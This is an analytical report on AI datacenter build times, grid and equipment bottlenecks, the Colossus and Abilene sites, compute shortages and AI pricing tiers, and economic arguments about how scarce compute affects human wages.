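A developer first has to secure land, permits and a source of power. In the SemiAnalysis article *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) treat a project as high-risk until it has at least two of the three. They note that getting from buying land to delivering a datacenter can take more than four years.

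Connecting to the grid is often the slowest step, because the local utility may have to build new power lines or plants. In several US metropolitan areas, the wait for a connection has reached seven to ten years.

Grid power arrives at a substation at high voltage. Transformers lower the voltage, and switchgear distributes the power and cuts it off if there is a fault. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*, a post on a vendor's blog, reports waits of 128 to 144 weeks for a power transformer and 45 to 80 weeks for switchgear. Knuhtsen and colleagues also find that most critical equipment takes more than a year to arrive.

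Construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, according to *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026), a study by the research firm Sightline Climate. Crews put up the shell and install the power and cooling systems. In an AI datacenter, liquid carries heat away from the chips, and chillers or cooling towers release it outdoors. Epoch AI allows 150 days from a finished roof to a working datacenter, which covers the interior work, racks and network. Engineers also have to test that everything works together under load.

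| Stage | Typical time | What can happen meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | Months to years | Grid application, equipment orders |
| Grid connection | Up to 7–10 years in crowded areas | Every other stage |
| Transformers and switchgear | 1–3 years | Permits, construction of the shell |
| Construction, including the next row | 12–18 months | Chip orders, work on further buildings |
| Finished roof to running chips | About 5 months | Construction of the next building |

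Because the stages overlap, the slowest one largely determines when a site can open:

opening date = the latest of (building ready, power available, electrical equipment delivered, chips delivered) + installation and testing

Suppose the building takes 11 months, the transformers take 30, the grid connection takes 60, installation and testing take another three, and the chips arrive on time. The table shows three ways to run this hypothetical project, with times in months from the start of construction.

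| Plan | Building | Power | Transformers | Site opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid power, everything begins on the same day | 11 | 60 | 30 | 63 |
| Gas turbines on site instead of the grid | 11 | 12 | 30 | 33 |
| Gas turbines, with transformers ordered 18 months early | 11 | 12 | 12 | 15 |

Finishing the building in six months instead of 11 would not bring any of these opening dates forward. Large cloud companies therefore order transformers and switchgear while they are still planning a site.

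### Colossus, Colossus 2 and Abilene

xAI, the developer of Grok and now part of SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI, built its first Colossus datacenter in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee. Fortune (2024) quotes Elon Musk as saying that the cluster of 100,000 H100 chips took 122 days "from start to finish". Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the first construction work to 24 April 2024 and the full 100,000 chips to 2 September, which is 131 days, so Musk's figure is about right. xAI had reportedly received an estimate of two years.

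Work on Colossus 2, also in Memphis, began in February 2025. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is part of its Stargate programme. The company Crusoe built it on open land, and Oracle owns the chips. The table's dates come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which combine satellite images with permits and company statements. The table's power figures are for IT power.

| Site | Work began | First 100 MW or more | Later stage | Estimated cost at later stage |
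|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | April 2024 | 139 MW after 4 months | 340 MW after 15 months | $12.9 billion |
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | 239 MW after 8 months | 946 MW after 15 months | $35.8 billion |
| Abilene | May 2024 | 103 MW after 16 months | 824 MW after 29 months | $31.2 billion |

Crusoe saved years at Abilene by working on several of the campus's eight identical buildings at once. The first took about 16 months from land clearing to operation, so building all eight one after another at that pace would have taken more than ten years. Oracle also began delivering racks to the first building about three months before it was fully running. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives the original plan as around two years and $32 billion, with about 3,000 workers on site in July 2025. The campus probably finished about five months late. Epoch AI estimated the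 November 2026 date for the last two buildings from how long an earlier building took, and Oracle has confirmed only the first six.

Each Abilene building holds the equivalent of about 127,000 H100s. At the earlier ratio of 14.6 human-equivalent workers per H100 equivalent, one building running a model like GPT-5 could supply 1.9 million workers, and the whole campus about 15 million. These worker estimates are as uncertain as the ratio.

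Claims about construction speed often measure different things, such as installed cooling or working computers. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) found that xAI installed about 200 megawatts of cooling at Colossus 2 in six months, while Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took 15 months to install that much at Abilene. Chips can run only after cooling is in place, so counting working computers gives longer times. By that measure, xAI was still more than twice as fast, with Colossus 2 reaching 239 megawatts in just under eight months and Abilene reaching 206 megawatts in just under 19.

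In January 2026, Musk presented Colossus 2 as the first gigawatt-scale cluster and said it would reach 1.5 gigawatts by April, according to Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world*. Epoch AI estimates that it had only 239 megawatts of IT power in January and 490 in April. These estimates can be off by a factor of about 1.5, but a SpaceX stock-market filing also gives only about 210 megawatts for the first group of chips.

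### How did xAI build so quickly?

xAI skipped the shell by buying buildings that already stood. Colossus 2 began in a warehouse of about a million square feet, and xAI later bought a second one nearby.

xAI also avoided waiting for the grid by bringing mobile gas generators to the first Colossus and connecting to the grid later. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by a firm that tracks energy projects, reports that the site had a permit for 15 turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 at the peak. Most have since gone, because the site can now draw about 300 megawatts from the grid.

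Colossus 2 had no utility power in May 2026. About 59 turbines at a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, supplied up to 1.3 gigawatts. Mississippi's regulator lets trailer-mounted turbines run for up to a year without an air permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center argues that xAI needed permits from the start, because federal law counts turbines that cannot move themselves as stationary.

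That dispute is still going on. The civil rights organisation NAACP and two environmental law groups sued in April. In response to a request for an emergency shutdown, xAI said its datacenters "cannot currently function" without the turbines. Campbell reported in July that the company said it would take a year to remove all the unpermitted turbines (2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas turbines*). A judge has since refused to dismiss the suit (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*), but Mississippi's permit board has upheld a permit for 41 permanent turbines (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

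The penalties so far are small next to the revenue. Daily Press' *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (2026) reports that the company expects fines of up to $6.1 million. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity at the two Colossus sites, or $6.1 million about every three and a half hours.

Expensive power can also pay for itself by bringing a datacenter into use sooner. SpaceX agreed in April to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion. If a gigawatt of computing hardware costs $30 billion and loses its value evenly over five years, each idle month wastes $500 million, so the turbines would be worth buying if they brought the site into use four months sooner. This calculation leaves out fuel and harms to people who live near the turbines, such as air pollution.

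### How often do schedules slip?

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when the largest US sites would reach one gigawatt of facility power: Colossus 2 in February 2026, Meta's Prometheus in May and Abilene in July. Colossus 2 reached that level between April and June, and Abilene probably reached it around November. At the end of November, Prometheus had 676 megawatts of IT power, which is probably less than one gigawatt of facility power once overheads are included. All three projects are well funded, but each was at least two months behind the forecast.

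In July 2026, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026 could be delayed* (Patrizio, 2026) reported a much larger delay, attributing the finding to Currence, an energy intelligence firm. Currence is the new name of Sightline Climate, as its founders explain in CTVC's *The IPO boom is back, baby! #300*. The figures match those Wang published on 24 February, so the July news was five months old.

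Wang counted 777 large datacenter projects that developers around the world had announced since 2024. About 140 of them, with at least 16 gigawatts of capacity, were due to open in 2026. Only about 5 gigawatts were under construction, and the other 11 gigawatts had made no visible progress. Of the capacity due in 2025, 26% was delayed. Wang concluded that 30% to 50% of the 2026 capacity was unlikely to open by the end of the year.

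TechSpot described the finding as 30% to 50% of US datacenters being "delayed or canceled", but Wang's figures were global and concerned delays. Latitude Media reported that Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations.

Knuhtsen and colleagues say Sightline's count of construction must be far too low, because the two largest US cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts for themselves. They also argue that much of the missing capacity was never going to open in 2026, because new developers announce huge sites before they have financing, equipment or a grid connection. In SemiAnalysis's own model, the forecast for North American sites that the largest cloud companies build for themselves had changed by only about 1% in six months, and the forecast for rented sites by less than 5%.

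SemiAnalysis sells a competing forecast, but Wang's own figures support part of the criticism. If construction had not begun by February on 11 of the 16 gigawatts, and building takes at least 12 months, 69% of the capacity would miss the year. Wang's lower estimate of 30% to 50% makes sense only if some sites were further along than they appeared.

Even if half of the 16 gigawatts due in 2026 were delayed, more capacity would open than in 2025. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that nearly 6 gigawatts opened in 2025, a record, and the 8 gigawatts that opened on time in 2026 would be about a third more. Wang's study shows that announced opening dates are unreliable, but SemiAnalysis's forecast is probably a better guide to how many chips will have power, because the companies that buy most of the chips have the sites closest to schedule.

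### Why do projects run late?

DataOne planned to build the first 50 megawatts of a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius in four months, using prefabricated parts. Late deliveries from suppliers added two months. The shell went up quickly, but the electrical and cooling systems took much longer. The whole job took 10 or 11 months, which Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider very fast. Latitude Media reports that delays are worst among smaller and newer developers, which may not allow time for ordinary setbacks.

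Factories can't make transformers and gas turbines fast enough to meet demand. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have sold out their main lines of equipment for the next three to four years. The bushing for the device that adjusts a transformer's voltage takes three to five years to arrive. Buyers pay deposits to hold a place in the queue, which favours companies with plenty of cash.

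Manufacturers have been slow to respond because a new factory takes two to three years to build and decades to earn back its cost. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* argues that at normal profit margins, such a factory is worth building only if AI demand lasts 10 to 30 years. Memory makers are wary of expanding for similar reasons. Some US developers now buy Chinese transformers instead, often through brokers.

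Grid queues are long partly because many requests are speculative. In April 2026, the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand of about 85. SemiAnalysis attributes 311 gigawatts of datacenter demand in the queue to phantom projects. A developer may apply in several places and build only where it is approved first, but the utility has to study every request. Texas now charges at least $100,000 for a study and requires applicants to prove they control the site, and speculative applications have begun to slow.

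Permits can delay even a well-funded project. Oracle and the developer STACK planned to power a Stargate site in New Mexico with two separate gas plants, each designed to emit just under the 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at which stricter rules apply. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. Oracle then switched to fuel cells, which produce much less pollution but still need gas from a new pipeline. New Mexico refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and federal regulators opened a full review of the route. Oracle told investors in June to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis forecasts that the site will first get power in 2029.

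Skilled workers are scarce too. Introl cites a shortage of 439,000 US construction workers, and *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) reports that top electricians earn $750,000 a year. At Abilene, employers paid inflated wages and provided housing on site. Prefabricated units move some work into factories, so a site needs fewer electricians, but DataOne's experience shows that they don't guarantee a fast finish.

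### Ways around the grid

On-site gas power is the main workaround for the largest sites. In Wang's data, less than 10% of projects have their own generation, including those that also use the grid, but they account for nearly half of the announced capacity. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* puts the generation planned for Stargate alone at 6.8 gigawatts.

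However, few sites can do without the grid entirely. Only 3% of the datacenters due in 2026 planned to rely solely on their own power. Developers who generate power on site instead of waiting for a grid connection have to wait for turbines, and they also need a pipeline and an air permit. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) concludes that on-site gas will probably save the project time but make its sites more expensive. xAI moved quickly partly because it rented existing turbines, but the stock is limited, so other developers can't all do the same.

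Batteries help when power is short for a few hours. The first Colossus has 119 large Tesla batteries, which can supply about 120 megawatts. They can cover a brief interruption or a spike in demand, but they have to recharge, so they can't replace a power plant.

They work well with a flexible grid connection, where the datacenter agrees to cut its use when the grid is under strain. Epoch AI describes arrangements in which a site cuts its load substantially for 1% to 5% of the time, or 88 to 438 hours a year, in return for power that the utility could not otherwise have promised. A site that shut down completely for 5% of the time over five years would lose three months of work, so the arrangement would be worthwhile if it connected the site more than three months earlier. But the cuts might come on hot weekday afternoons, when employers also want to use their agents.

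Inference can also use smaller, existing buildings. A training run needs many chips working closely together, but a copy of a model may need only one rack or a few, and it can run far from its users. However, the newest racks are hard to install in old rooms. An ordinary datacenter commonly supplies about 10 kilowatts per rack, while an NVL72 rack uses more than 100. A room with power for 100 ordinary racks could therefore run fewer than ten NVL72s, and it might also need liquid cooling and stronger floors.

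Power and cooling equipment for new sites takes 18 to 24 months to arrive, according to a vice president of the chip company SambaNova in *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites* (Anthony, 2026). SambaNova sells air-cooled racks for existing sites, and the same vice president is the article's source for their advantages.

An owner can instead replace the old chips in a working AI datacenter. If each year's new chips do 1.3 times as much calculation per watt as the previous year's, replacing three-year-old chips gives about 2.2 times as much computing from the same power. This makes sense when power is scarcer than chips, but it takes useful chips out of service when chips are scarcer.

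### Local opposition

Residents object to datacenters because of electricity bills, water use, noise and pollution. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 US states had proposed pausing new building permits for datacenters. Wang told Latitude Media that community resistance had become a significant reason planned projects were dropped.

*Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that voters across the United States overwhelmingly rejected datacenter projects on 3 November 2026. The votes will probably have little effect on the capacity that opens in 2027, because most of the sites for it must already be under construction.

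Knuhtsen and colleagues argued in June that opposition mostly stops projects that exist only on paper, and that an experienced developer who is blocked in one county moves to another. They pointed out that Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide ban, had less than 5 megawatts planned. But they wrote before the November votes, and moving becomes harder as more places refuse. The effect will probably show up in sites due from 2028 onward. Some places still welcome datacenters. Musk announced two more in Southaven the week before the election.

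### Money, power and chips

At $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, even the largest companies are reaching the limit of what they can fund from operating cash flow. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 estimate that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use savings. An August case study of Anthropic's expansion still concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute.

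By October, Bryant saw borrowing costs rising and lenders becoming more selective. New developers are the most exposed to this tightening. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, finds that companies building their first datacenter account for almost half of planned US capacity. For example, SoftBank-backed SB Energy has contracts for 8.8 gigawatts but no datacenter in operation.

Delays make datacenter companies harder to finance. The London company Nscale has a $44.6 billion contract to supply Anthropic with compute, but Anthropic may be able to leave without penalty if Nscale misses its delivery dates. Nscale's lenders therefore have to consider the risk that transformers or other equipment will arrive late.

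Analysts at Morgan Stanley expect some chips to sit idle for lack of power. They estimate that through 2028, US datacenters will have about a third less electricity than they would need to run the chips likely to be sold. This forecast and the evidence that memory limits chip production could both be right, because memory could limit how many chips companies can buy while power limits how many they can switch on. Which limit matters more may vary by company. Amazon usually buys servers only a few months before a site opens, so if a building is late, it may postpone an order rather than store unused servers.

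A shortage of that size would matter less than it sounds if compute otherwise kept growing at its recent rate. With a third less compute than expected, the world would have two thirds of the planned amount. At 3.4-fold growth a year, the delay is:

delay in months = 12 × ln(1.5) ÷ ln(3.4) ≈ 4

The number of AI copies would then reach any given level about four months late. The delay would keep growing if power supply kept expanding more slowly than chip production. There is no sign of this so far at the largest sites. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is about 2.3-fold growth a year. With computing per watt growing 1.3-fold a year, that is enough for computing capacity to roughly triple each year.

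## Who gets AI labour when there is too little hardware?

When employers want more copies of a system than the available chips can run, the price depends on how much a copy is worth to the last customer who gets one, rather than on what it costs to run. Suppose a supplier can run 1,000 copies of an agent at a cost of $2 an hour each. The table gives invented figures for how many copies each of four groups of employers wants and the most each group would pay after allowing for checking and errors.

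| Work | Copies wanted | Highest price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | 600 | $150 |
| Contract law | 500 | $80 |
| Bookkeeping | 3,000 | $25 |
| Customer support | 5,000 | $15 |

At $80 an hour, the chip designers take 600 copies and the law firms take the other 400. Bookkeepers get none, although a copy costs $2 to run and is worth $25 to them. If the supplier had hardware for 5,000 copies, the price would fall to $15, and every bookkeeper could have one. Competition could push the price close to $2 only after suppliers had enough hardware for all 9,100 copies.

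A shortage can therefore confine a cheap system to well-paid work, just as a high running cost would. But instead of rationing by price, suppliers can charge less than $80 and limit each customer's use, in which case some bookkeepers get copies while some chip designers don't.

### Is demand growing faster than supply?

In May 2026, Epoch AI compared growth in demand for tokens with growth in the number the world's chips can produce, which rises 3.4-fold a year. Nobody measures demand directly, so Epoch AI looked at how many tokens suppliers were already processing. Google said it handled 1.2 billion a second across its services. Exponential View, a technology newsletter, put the total for all suppliers at about 5 billion a second. Both figures had grown about tenfold in a year.

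At that time there were enough chips. If Google's count includes eight input tokens for each output token, Google was generating about 130 million output tokens a second. The GB200 and GB300 chips alone could have generated 20 billion a second on requests of that length.

The concern is the difference in growth rates. If both continued, with prices and model sizes fixed, the gap would widen about threefold each year:

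demand ÷ supply after t years = today's ratio × (10 ÷ 3.4)^t ≈ today's ratio × 2.9^t

Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens programmers would need if they used AI as heavily as those at the companies that use it most. There were about 30 million software engineers in 2025, and about 47% of developers in one survey used AI every day, which suggests about 14 million daily users. If each used one million output tokens a day, the average at Meta, together they would need roughly 200 million tokens a second. If each used 25 million a day, the amount Apple's $300 limit would buy from Kimi K2.6, they would need 4 billion tokens a second. The table shows how long each level of demand would take to overtake the supply from GB200 and GB300 chips.

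| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Supply per second | Demand starts at 200 million | Demand starts at 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 5 months |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10 months | Already 8 times supply |

The 4 billion figure is closer to a thought experiment than a forecast, because $300 is a limit, not what a typical engineer uses. The supply figures leave out about 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, but they assume that none of the counted chips are training models.

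The tenfold growth rate has weaknesses too. Epoch AI doesn't know which models produced the tokens, or how much of the growth came from small ones. Many suppliers also cut their prices during the period, which encourages use. The count includes only tokens that suppliers processed, so it misses demand from customers they turned away. If the number of tokens processed grew tenfold while the chips' capacity to run a fixed model grew 3.4-fold, much of the difference probably came from smaller and more efficient models.

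More efficiency of that kind could close the gap. The compute needed for the same work would have to fall by a factor of about 2.9 each year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated the gain from algorithms at slightly more than threefold. However, efficiency also creates demand, because more tasks become worth giving to an AI system when each one costs less.

Epoch AI expects a hardware shortage to raise the price of tokens from the largest models, and suppliers would reserve those models for valuable work such as programming. Everyday users would move to smaller models, but they might lose little because those models are improving quickly.

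### Usage limits and pricing tiers

A subscription with a flat price needs a usage limit even when chips are plentiful, because extra use costs the customer nothing. Limits that change with the time of day, or when new hardware arrives, are better evidence of a shortage.

Anthropic both tightened and loosened Claude's usage limits in 2026. Its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* doubled the five-hour allowance for two weeks, but not between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays. Anthropic also reduced some subscribers' limits at peak hours. In May, it rented all of SpaceX's first Colossus datacenter, which has more than 220,000 chips. *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that Anthropic was ending the peak-hour reduction in Claude Code, doubling the tool's five-hour limits and letting software customers send more requests to its Opus models. Morningstar's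 *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that Anthropic had been rationing access while its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion.

Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% on 13 May as a temporary offer, which it extended four times, according to Notebookcheck. On 14 September, it replaced the offer with a permanent increase of 25% over the limits before the offer. Reece (2026), a blogger, calls this bad news and quotes Anthropic's calculation that it was a 17% cut from the summer level.

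Android Authority's *ChatGPT Plus users have annoying limits to slow them down once again* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI restored five-hour limits on its agents for Plus subscribers, to help manage its compute. Customers on the more expensive Pro plans were exempt.

In September, OpenAI introduced a $500 monthly plan and halved the usage allowance on its $200 plan, with the cut reaching existing subscribers at the end of October (Constantin, *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*, 2026). Among the Pro plans, only the $500 one includes the Ultrafast mode (OpenAI, *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*), which OpenAI says uses up the allowance at eight times the standard rate. Subscribers who reach their limit can buy credits to keep working. Albergotti (*OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*, 2026) took the new tiers as a sign that OpenAI was short of compute.

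Customers can find it hard to tell how much usage they are buying. A US judge has let key claims proceed in a lawsuit over Anthropic's offer of "5x or 20x more usage" on its Max plans, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*.

Large companies negotiate discounts by committing to spend a certain amount. At Anthropic, the discount is typically around 15%. *Anthropic's Hard Cap vs OpenAI's Soft Touch* (Parekh, 2026) summarises reporting by The Information that Anthropic ends the discount as soon as a customer reaches the agreed amount. Each further token then costs about 18% more (1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.18). OpenAI gives customers the rest of that month and the next to negotiate. The big cloud companies usually let the discount continue.

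### Would a company short of chips cut its prices?

In September, OpenAI halved the price of some new models for customers who use them through intermediaries such as OpenRouter. CodeRabbit, which spends tens of millions of dollars a year on AI, bought mostly from Anthropic six months ago and now buys mostly from OpenAI. OpenAI also gives subscribers resets that restore a used-up allowance in full. Megalaa and colleagues credit the resets with part of the growth in OpenAI's programming agent, and say the resets forced Anthropic several times to abandon planned cuts to its own limits.

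A company that could sell all its capacity at the old price would have little reason to cut it. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the new models cost less per task as well as per token. If they also need less compute, OpenAI could lower the price and still serve more customers with the same chips. It may also be accepting lower profits to win customers back.

Anthropic's strict terms are also ambiguous evidence of a shortage. Parekh attributes them to scarce compute, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in revenue, and its plans to go public. Anthropic reportedly told a business partner that its gross margin was around 75%, which means customers paid about four times what it cost to serve them. Such a margin could come from a shortage or from having the product customers want most.

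The clearest evidence of a shortage is that Anthropic cut usage limits at busy hours in the spring and raised them as soon as it had more chips. By autumn, the pressure varied by company and plan. Heavy users of agents on flat-price subscriptions faced tighter limits, but the general rise in token prices that Epoch AI had predicted did not happen.

### Serving customers or building the next model

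Developers can change the number of copies they run without buying more chips, by moving compute between research and serving customers. By the earlier estimate, half of OpenAI's compute in December 2025 could supply about 13 million human-equivalent workers. Moving another tenth of its total compute from research to customers would add 2.5 million. Stopping all research would double the supply to about 25 million, the same increase that seven months of growth in the world's chips would bring.

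SpaceX's deal to lease Colossus to Anthropic was a transfer of this kind between companies. Musk said he could lease it out because SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2, Morningstar reports. Even if each of the 220,000 chips counted as only one H100 equivalent, together they could run about 3.2 million AI workers using a model like GPT-5. Anthropic expected to have the chips within the month, far sooner than it could have built a datacenter.

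A developer can shift its hardware from research to running copies only once, and doing so slows its progress. Suppose two developers have the same hardware. One splits it evenly between research and running copies, which lets it run 50 copies at first, and its research makes its models three times as efficient each year. The other stops research and runs 100 copies. After about seven and a half months, both run 100. After a year, the first runs 150 and the second still runs 100, unless it can copy its rival's improvements.

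Copies that do AI research compete for chips with customers, training and experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* guesses very roughly that developers use 60% of their compute for customers, 30% for training and 10% for experiments. It argues that experiments, not researchers, limit progress, and quotes a Google DeepMind researcher's guess that ten times the compute would make the Gemini programme about five times as fast. If experiments are the limit, an AI system whose research ideas were no better than the best people's would take compute from experiments without improving them, so the developer should run no copies of it.

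The argument holds for copies that only propose ideas. But agents can also write the code for an experiment or catch mistakes that would waste a long run, which may be why OpenAI's researchers use so many of them.

The economist Pascual Restrepo worked out the best split for a whole economy in which AI can do every job, including science. In *We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), the share of compute that should go to science in the long run is:

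share = g ÷ (βρ + (1 + β)γg)

Here g is the growth rate of compute, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, γ is how strongly they prefer steady consumption over time, and β is how quickly new discoveries get harder to make. When g is much larger than ρ, science's share of compute is close to 1 ÷ ((1 + β)γ). With γ = 1, that is half if β = 1 and a quarter if β = 3. If science has catching up to do, its share should start higher and then fall, because early discoveries make all later work more productive. A company might choose a different split, because it needs customers' money to pay for its chips and can't keep all the benefits of its discoveries.

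### Could scarce compute leave work for people?

*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) argues that people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better at every task. The argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should do the work for which it gives up the least. Econlib defends the same view, arguing that time limits people and compute limits AI.

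In Smith's example, a unit of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. Suppose that her next-best job would produce $50, a figure added here to complete the sum:

AI as doctor, person in the other job = $1,000 + $50 = $1,050

AI as engineer, person as doctor = $2,000 + $200 = $2,200

The second arrangement produces more than twice as much, so the person should see the patient even though the AI is five times better at it.

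Many technologists replied that compute would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answers that more AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI's most valuable uses, so there will always be a better use for it than the least valuable work.

The argument depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people. Smith gives the example of horses, which were still best at pulling things after cars arrived but competed with other uses for city land and human effort. People and AI both need energy and land, so datacenter owners could bid up the prices of both until people could not afford to live. Smith thinks chip factories are a tighter limit than energy, because the cost of building one has doubled about every four years. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he added that it could be read as a case for some legal limit on datacenters.

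### Restrepo's ceiling on wages

Smith's example shows who should do the work, but it doesn't guarantee the doctor's pay. The AI does the work of five doctors, so an employer can replace an hour of her work with a fifth of a unit of compute. No employer needs to pay her more per hour than that compute costs. The table extends the example to lower values of compute.

| Value of a unit of compute elsewhere | Cost of replacing the doctor's hour | Most she can earn |
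|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $400 | $200, the value of her work |
| $1,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $500 | $100 | $100 |
| $50 | $10 | $10 |

Restrepo derives this ceiling for a whole economy. He assumes that AI can eventually do all work with a finite amount of compute, and that the world's compute keeps growing. Having a worker is then equivalent to having some extra compute, and total output, in the case where AI does some of every kind of work, becomes:

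output = A × (Q + H)

A worker earns the output from one more unit of compute, multiplied by the compute needed to replace them in their most demanding task. Labour's share of income is H ÷ (Q + H), where H is the compute needed to replace all human workers and Q is the computers' total compute. This share approaches zero as Q grows and H stays the same.

This seems to contradict comparative advantage, which suggests that AI should specialise and leave other work to people. Restrepo answers that the economy can't keep growing without more of certain "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy and advancing science. If people alone did part of that work, it would limit everything else while compute kept growing, so it eventually pays to use AI there too. Other work, such as hospitality or live performance, may still be done only by people, but their pay stays below the cost of replacing them.

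Restrepo concludes that total wages would be higher than before AI, because workers could always run the old economy among themselves without AI, and wouldn't accept less than they could earn there. Wages in some occupations could still fall, and the argument fails if workers need land or energy that AI's owners also want.

A hardware shortage also makes wages change more smoothly, because AI takes over tasks gradually, starting with those that need the least compute. If AI's abilities are the limit instead, a new ability can spread at once and wages can suddenly drop.

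### Replies to both arguments

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that workers would gain if today's partial automation became full automation. Wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. They also object that Restrepo takes the growth of compute for granted. Yearly improvements in processors' performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. If chips and algorithms stop improving, more computing power will cost proportionally more.

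They expect a slow transition because AI cost far more than people on many tasks. One of their examples was ARC-AGI-2, where they cited a best AI score of 16% against 62% for the average person, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% about a year later.

Others think comparative advantage is the wrong tool. Newman (2024) argues in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* that it relies on simplifying assumptions that fail when AI is very different from earlier technology. *If it can be done by AI, it probably will be* presents a toy model in which compute does not limit AI's work. In one scenario, employment in simpler work is 28% below its baseline by 2030 while wages for more complex work rise, and by 2040 people can no longer compete for simple tasks. These results follow largely from the assumed supply of compute, so they illustrate the disagreement with Smith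 but do little to settle it.

Smith and Restrepo agree that using compute always means giving up something else. The effect on wages depends on how much the thing given up is worth compared with the compute needed to replace a person. On the software tasks where AI costs about 3% as much as an engineer, excluding checking and failed attempts, a shortage would have to raise the price of AI about 33-fold before the engineer could compete on cost alone.

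## Can copies be added faster than people can be trained?

A supplier with spare chips can start another copy of a model in seconds, while an accountant usually needs a four-year degree. But an employer can also hire an accountant who has already qualified, and a supplier may have no spare chips. "Faster" can also mean four different things:

- how soon the first extra worker can start
- how many workers arrive each year
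- how much each one costs to add
- how easily the new capacity can move to other work

### How long does it take to train people?

The US figures in the table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, *Accountants and Auditors*, *Registered Nurses* and *Physicians and Surgeons*. The last column shows how long each occupation would take to grow by 100,000 jobs at the bureau's projected rate.

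| Occupation | Training after secondary school | Jobs | Growth per year | Time to add 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers and testers | About 4 years | 1.91 million | 18,500 | 5 years |
| Accountants and auditors | About 4 years, or 5 for a public accounting licence | 1.58 million | 7,300 | 14 years |
| Registered nurses | 2 to 4 years | 3.39 million | 16,600 | 6 years |
| Doctors | 11 to 17 years, plus 1 to 3 for a subspecialty | 863,000 | 3,100 | 32 years |

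These projections reflect expected demand, so the United States could probably train people faster if employers wanted more of them. But most newcomers replace people who leave. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 106,100 openings a year for developers and testers, nearly six times the yearly growth in jobs.

Universities respond to demand, but slowly. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer science has highest increase in bachelors earners* reports that US students earned 51,696 bachelor's degrees in computing in 2013–14 and 112,720 in 2022–23. Computing had the largest increase of any field, but the number of graduates still took about eight years to double. The Clearinghouse's *Computer science enrollment is cooling* (2026) reports that enrolment has since fallen, so there will probably be fewer graduates around 2030, regardless of demand at that time.

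Doctors also need hospital training posts, called residencies. The NRMP, which matches medical graduates with these posts, placed 38,354 people in first-year posts in 2026, 1.8% more than in 2025 (NRMP, 2026). At that rate, the yearly intake would double in about 39 years. Nearly 9,700 applicants did not get a first-year post in the main round, although it left 2,862 residency posts unfilled. Training more medical students would therefore not be enough by itself to add doctors faster.

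The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the US labour force to grow from 170.8 million people in 2025 to 176.3 million in 2035. At that rate, 0.3% a year, it would take about 220 years to double.

### Quicker ways to find skilled people

An employer can often hire an experienced developer within weeks or months, but another firm may lose that developer. Retraining adds to the number of people in an occupation and can be quicker than training from scratch. People with a degree in another field can take an accelerated nursing programme, and some bookkeepers get junior accounting jobs and advance from there. However, people may still need training after they qualify. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Registered nurses*, a fact sheet on job requirements, reports that 54.3% of nurses needed on-the-job training in 2025.

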